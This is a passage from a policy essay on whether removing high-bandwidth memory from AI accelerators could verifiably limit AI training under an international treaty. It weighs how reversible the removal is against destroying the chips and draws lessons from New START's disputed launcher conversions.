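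The old chips also have a software advantage. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's software is years behind NVIDIA's, and that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to NVIDIA after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a run. However, Huawei controls the firmware of its own chips, while a restored H100 has to work with NVIDIA's. Because rebonding has no track record, I think a plant manager with scarce memory would probably choose the proven process over a possible twofold gain.

 

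The case for reusing old dies is stronger with newer accelerators. A B300 does 13.5 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers with eight stacks, while a 950DT does 2 quadrillion with four, so each stack supports more than three times as much computation on a B300. Restoring B300s would provide more computation per stack than building 950DTs even if only 24% of the restored B300s worked, which would require a success rate of about 84% per stack.

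But a state that can buy or make the latest logic dies would do better to put memory on those. Epoch AI gives Rubin 35 quadrillion operations per second on the same measure, also with eight stacks. Each stack on a new Rubin die would therefore support about 2.6 times as much computation as one on a restored B300, with none of the risk.

Old logic dies would become scarcer than memory in two situations. In the first, an agreement stops the production of new AI processors but leaves memory plants running, since memory also goes into phones and ordinary servers. Stripped chips would then be the only large supply of logic dies, and every good memory stack would be worth attaching to one. In the second, China has plenty of HBM but still lacks advanced logic. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in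 computation per gigabyte grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. The first Ascend chip to come close to the B200's peak speed is due in late 2028, so until then stripped B200s would be better processors than any China could make.

### How the answer differs between states

South Korea has HBM makers and packaging plants, so a shortage of memory or packaging equipment would not hold it back for long. It would be limited mainly by the condition of the stripped chips, NVIDIA's firmware and the sales that South Korean memory makers would give up. It would have little reason to reuse old logic dies as long as it could get new ones. Removing memory restrains such a state only if inspectors also monitor its memory output or its packaging lines.

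A state that packages chips but has no HBM maker of its own depends on imports. Taiwan's packaging companies are in roughly this position, since they rely on the three big memory makers for their stacks. They handle so many that half a million could go missing from the accounts in a busy year, which is about 1% of the 47 million in NVIDIA's chips alone. A smaller packaging industry would find it harder to hide a purchase of that size. China is currently closer to the states that depend on imports than to South Korea's group, but it is moving toward South Korea's group as CXMT expands.

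A state with neither the equipment nor the memory would have to send its stripped chips abroad, or build a packaging line from nothing and then find memory for it. Many countries with large AI data centers are in this position. They could buy the bonding tools, which are mostly free of export controls, but their staff would need experience that few people outside the existing plants have. Smuggling in intact accelerators would probably be easier than restoring stripped ones, because a smuggler would need to move one finished chip instead of five loose memory stacks, and the chip would work on arrival.

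## Making removal hard to reverse, compared with destroying the chip

A state with packaging plants and a stock of memory could probably restore a large fleet of stripped accelerators within about a year. Inspectors could lengthen that time by also destroying the removed stacks, ruining the sites where new ones would attach, or damaging the processor's own memory circuits. Each step makes removal more like destroying the chip, so it gives up some of removal's advantages.

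### What treaty proposals do with existing chips

No published proposal appears to mention removing HBM. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on large AI training runs. Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors would check how the owners use the chips. Owners could keep running existing models.

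This draft would give an owner little reason to strip a chip. Its rules cover any cluster that exceeds a limit on either computing speed or memory. Speed means the processor's rated peak, so an H100 with no memory still counts as a whole H100. Surplus and broken chips count as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell their parts without permission. An owner would therefore get no credit for stripping a chip and could not freely sell the memory.

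Negotiators could fix this by giving stripped chips a lower rating, but they would struggle to choose one. For an H100 with one stack left, a rating of one fifth would be about right for decoding but too low for training, while one half would be too high for decoding.

The draft also lets inspectors cap a chip's memory bandwidth to help distinguish permitted use from prohibited training. Removing memory stacks would impose such a cap physically, but it would slow permitted use more than training. Limits on the network between chips suit the purpose better because, as Scher and colleagues point out, training needs much more network bandwidth than running a finished model does.

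Scher and colleagues also consider destroying existing chips, which would lengthen the "breakout time", the time a violator needs to build a dangerous AI after deciding to try. If states dismantled the chip industry as well, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild it. But Scher and colleagues think inspectors can track chips and check their use well enough that the extra time is not clearly worth losing every chip. Removal might appeal to a negotiator who worries more about breakout than they do but doesn't want to destroy the hardware.

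*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals, including this draft. Five include limits on bandwidth or latency, four include kill switches, and two include caps on computing speed or numerical precision. HBM comes up only as a supply bottleneck that makes new chips easier to track.

These controls all leave the chip intact, and many rely on electronics or firmware that the owner might tamper with. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could get around remote monitoring on current chips. Removing memory does not depend on secure firmware, which is an advantage for the millions of chips already in use.

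Removal also avoids raising owners' fears that inspectors will see their data and software, a problem that Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects with verification features built into chips. A stripped chip in storage runs nothing, so there is little to see. But in Baker's history of nuclear inspections, inspectors who concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones. A workshop for developing a rebonding process could be much smaller than a nuclear plant, and so harder to find.

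### Ways to make removal last

The table compares five measures with destroying the whole chip. No treaty text or published trial covers any of the five, so the entries are inferences from the engineering.

| Measure | What a violator must replace | Use left to the owner | What an inspector must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the removed stacks | The memory | Whatever the stripped chip can do | The stacks destroyed match the sites emptied |
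| Hold the stacks in custody | The memory, unless the violator seizes it | The same, plus a claim on the memory | Every stack is still in the store |
| Mill away the bond sites | The memory and the interposer | The same, if the package survives | No usable pads remain |
| Damage the memory interface | The memory and the logic die | The same, if the rest of the die survives | The damaged circuits no longer work |
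| Guard the stripped chips | The memory, after taking the chips | Use at the guarded site only | Every chip is present and still stripped |
| Destroy the chip | Everything | None | Every listed chip went into the shredder |

Destroying the stacks is the easiest measure to add, because milling into the base die already destroys them. Destroying them denies the violator the only supply of memory certain to match the processor. This matters most for a state that is short of HBM, as China currently is.

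Custody preserves the memory's value, but it requires removing the stacks intact, and the salvage workshops reportedly break many of them. If the stacks were stored on the owner's territory, a violator would also have the parts needed to reverse the removal. Keeping them in a third country would be nearly as safe as destroying them, provided that country stayed neutral.

Milling away the bond sites rules out soldering new memory onto the old package. The violator would have to move the logic die to a new interposer, which a state with thousands of identical chips would probably do anyway. Milling would therefore mainly stop small-scale restoration. It also risks damaging the processor, because the cutter has to go into the thin interposer. In a CoWoS-L package, the silicon bridge between the stack and the logic die may be a safer target, since cutting it might disable only that link.

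Damaging the memory interface is the only one of the five that defeats both methods of rebonding, because nobody can repair circuits inside a finished die. There are at least two ways it might work:

- NVIDIA might be able to switch the circuits off permanently, though perhaps only before a chip leaves the factory.
- An inspector could apply too much voltage to the exposed contacts at an empty site and burn out the circuits behind them. This could also damage the rest of the processor, and it requires a bare site, so milling partway into the base die would not be enough.

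On an H100, the inspector would have to treat the idle sixth site too, in case a violator wired it up on a new interposer. The inspector could also leave one interface and its stack alone. If the firmware allowed it, the accelerator would then work with that one stack but could never use more.

Guarding the stripped chips gives other states warning, though it doesn't make the chips technically harder to restore. If a government expelled inspectors from a warehouse of intact accelerators, it could use the accelerators as soon as it installed them. If the accelerators had been stripped, other states would have months to respond. Guards also matter because a small restored fleet would be hard to find later. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders could detect most data centers with 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tried to hide them, but that smaller ones would be much harder to detect.

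### The dispute over converted launchers

The United States and Russia have already argued over whether a disabled weapon still counts under a treaty. New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and nuclear bombers, and to 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the second limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve that it could deploy quickly to break out of the treaty. A launcher or bomber stopped counting once its owner made it unable to use nuclear weapons.

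The United States used this rule for 56 missile tubes, four on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. As Podvig (2018) understands it in *New START controversies*, the Navy removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the covers shut. The Air Force also converted some of its B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. By Russia's account, relayed in TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, technicians removed a switch that enables nuclear weapons, along with its connection box, fitted a plate to block the switch, and capped the wiring.

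Russia objected that it could not confirm the results. In a February statement reported by TASS, its Foreign Ministry accused the United States of "unilaterally excluding" 56 launchers and 41 bombers from the count, which together equal about 12% of the limit of 800. The US Air Force puts the number of converted bombers at 30. The other 11 may be retired aircraft in storage, but neither count comes with a breakdown.

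Russia also complained that the United States had relabeled four silos used for training so that they no longer counted. In 2018, a Russian official said talks on extending the treaty would have to wait until the United States fully complied. The two countries extended it in 2021, but Russia repeated its complaint that year, according to Space War's *Russia publishes nuclear arms numbers, accuses US of misleading data*.

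The US answered that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. While the treaty was in force, Russian inspectors could check that the tubes were still disabled. A US government report in 2020 found both countries in full compliance, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point. The tubes could still take a missile, so he argued that they should count unless the Navy poured concrete into them or did something similar. He partly changed his mind after rereading the treaty's protocol, which let the owner choose among several procedures, such as making the tube too small for a missile or removing launch equipment. The protocol also gave Russia the right to confirm the result, but did not specify what would happen if Russia was not convinced. Podvig understands that the treaty left out more specific procedures partly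 because Russia had complained about the cost of conversions under an earlier treaty.

Later events support Russia's claim that the changes were reversible. The Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 B-52s would cost $4.5 million, or $150,000 each (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). An official called the work "relatively easy", although the Air Force expected it to take until 2029. *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (U.S. Congress, 2025) provides $62 million, which the government could not commit before March 2026, to convert Ohio-class submarine tubes to accept more missiles. If that covers all 56 tubes, it is about $1.1 million per tube.

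After the treaty expired, the Air Force said it was ready to restore the bombers if ordered to, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. The funding and readiness show that a state may plan for reversal while an agreement is still in force, but not that anyone has converted a bomber or a tube back. In 2023, a US commission had recommended such planning, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*.

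An agreement on HBM could avoid much of this argument by specifying the exact procedure for each chip model, the sites it applies to and the evidence that determines whether it worked. If the text only required a chip to be "incapable" of large-scale AI work, owners would have reason to choose the cheapest and most reversible method. Negotiators should also consider the parts a violator would reinstall. New START did not limit spare missiles in storage, so it allowed the United States to keep missiles ready for reopened tubes. An agreement that did not cover HBM production would likewise allow a violator to keep replacement memory ready.

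The comparison has limits, and they point in different directions:

- The US military already knew how to restore its tubes and bombers, while nobody has shown that they can put HBM back on a used accelerator. Memory removal is therefore probably harder to reverse.
- Inspectors can keep track of 14 submarines much more easily than 100,000 chips, which an owner could split up and move.
- A converted B-52 is still a useful conventional bomber, but a fully stripped accelerator does very little. The United States gave up less by converting than a chip owner would by stripping.

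### Removal against destruction

The best argument for removal is that governments are more likely to agree to it than to destroying the chips. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so 100,000 of them would cost about $3 billion. Destroying them would leave the owner without that hardware if the other side cheated or the agreement collapsed. A government that removes the memory keeps the processors and some chance of using them again. If it removes only part of each chip's memory, it can keep running AI models in the meantime.

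The savings may be smaller than they look. At the reported Shenzhen price, the five stacks on an H100 are worth about two thirds of the chip's price. A legal buyer would probably pay less than smugglers' prices, but destroying all the memory would still destroy much of the chip's value.

Removal also can't easily provide both security and continued use. An H100 with one memory stack left is worth keeping, but it can still train models. Removing every stack is much safer, but it leaves the owner with little of value except the chance to reverse the removal, which the other side wants to prevent.

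Destruction is simpler. It works on every chip design, requires no untested engineering and gives the inspector a list to check off. Most importantly, nobody has to monitor the memory supply to prevent the old chips from being restored. Scher and colleagues would monitor HBM production anyway to keep track of new chips, but a small leak is more dangerous when a large stock of stripped processors could be refitted with the diverted memory.

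However, destroyed chips can be replaced. NVIDIA's suppliers could replace 100,000 accelerators in days and Huawei's suppliers could do so in weeks, though Huawei's chips are slower. Destruction therefore achieves little unless the agreement also limits new production. If memory is removed instead, the agreement has to control loose memory as well as new chips.

Removal would also affect the two most important parties unequally. The United States has easier access to HBM than China, so if both stripped the same number of chips, the United States could restore its chips sooner. China might therefore prefer destruction, or insist that inspectors damage the memory interfaces on both countries' chips.

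Damaging all but one of a chip's memory interfaces could in principle leave the owner with a working chip that new memory could not restore to full speed. But removal is easier to accept because it is reversible, and this damage would not be. The chip would also keep some capacity for training, and nobody has tested the procedure. Until someone does, destruction is the safer choice for chips that must never return to full use. Ordinary removal, with the stacks destroyed and the chips under guard, makes more sense where a delay of several months would give other states enough time to respond.
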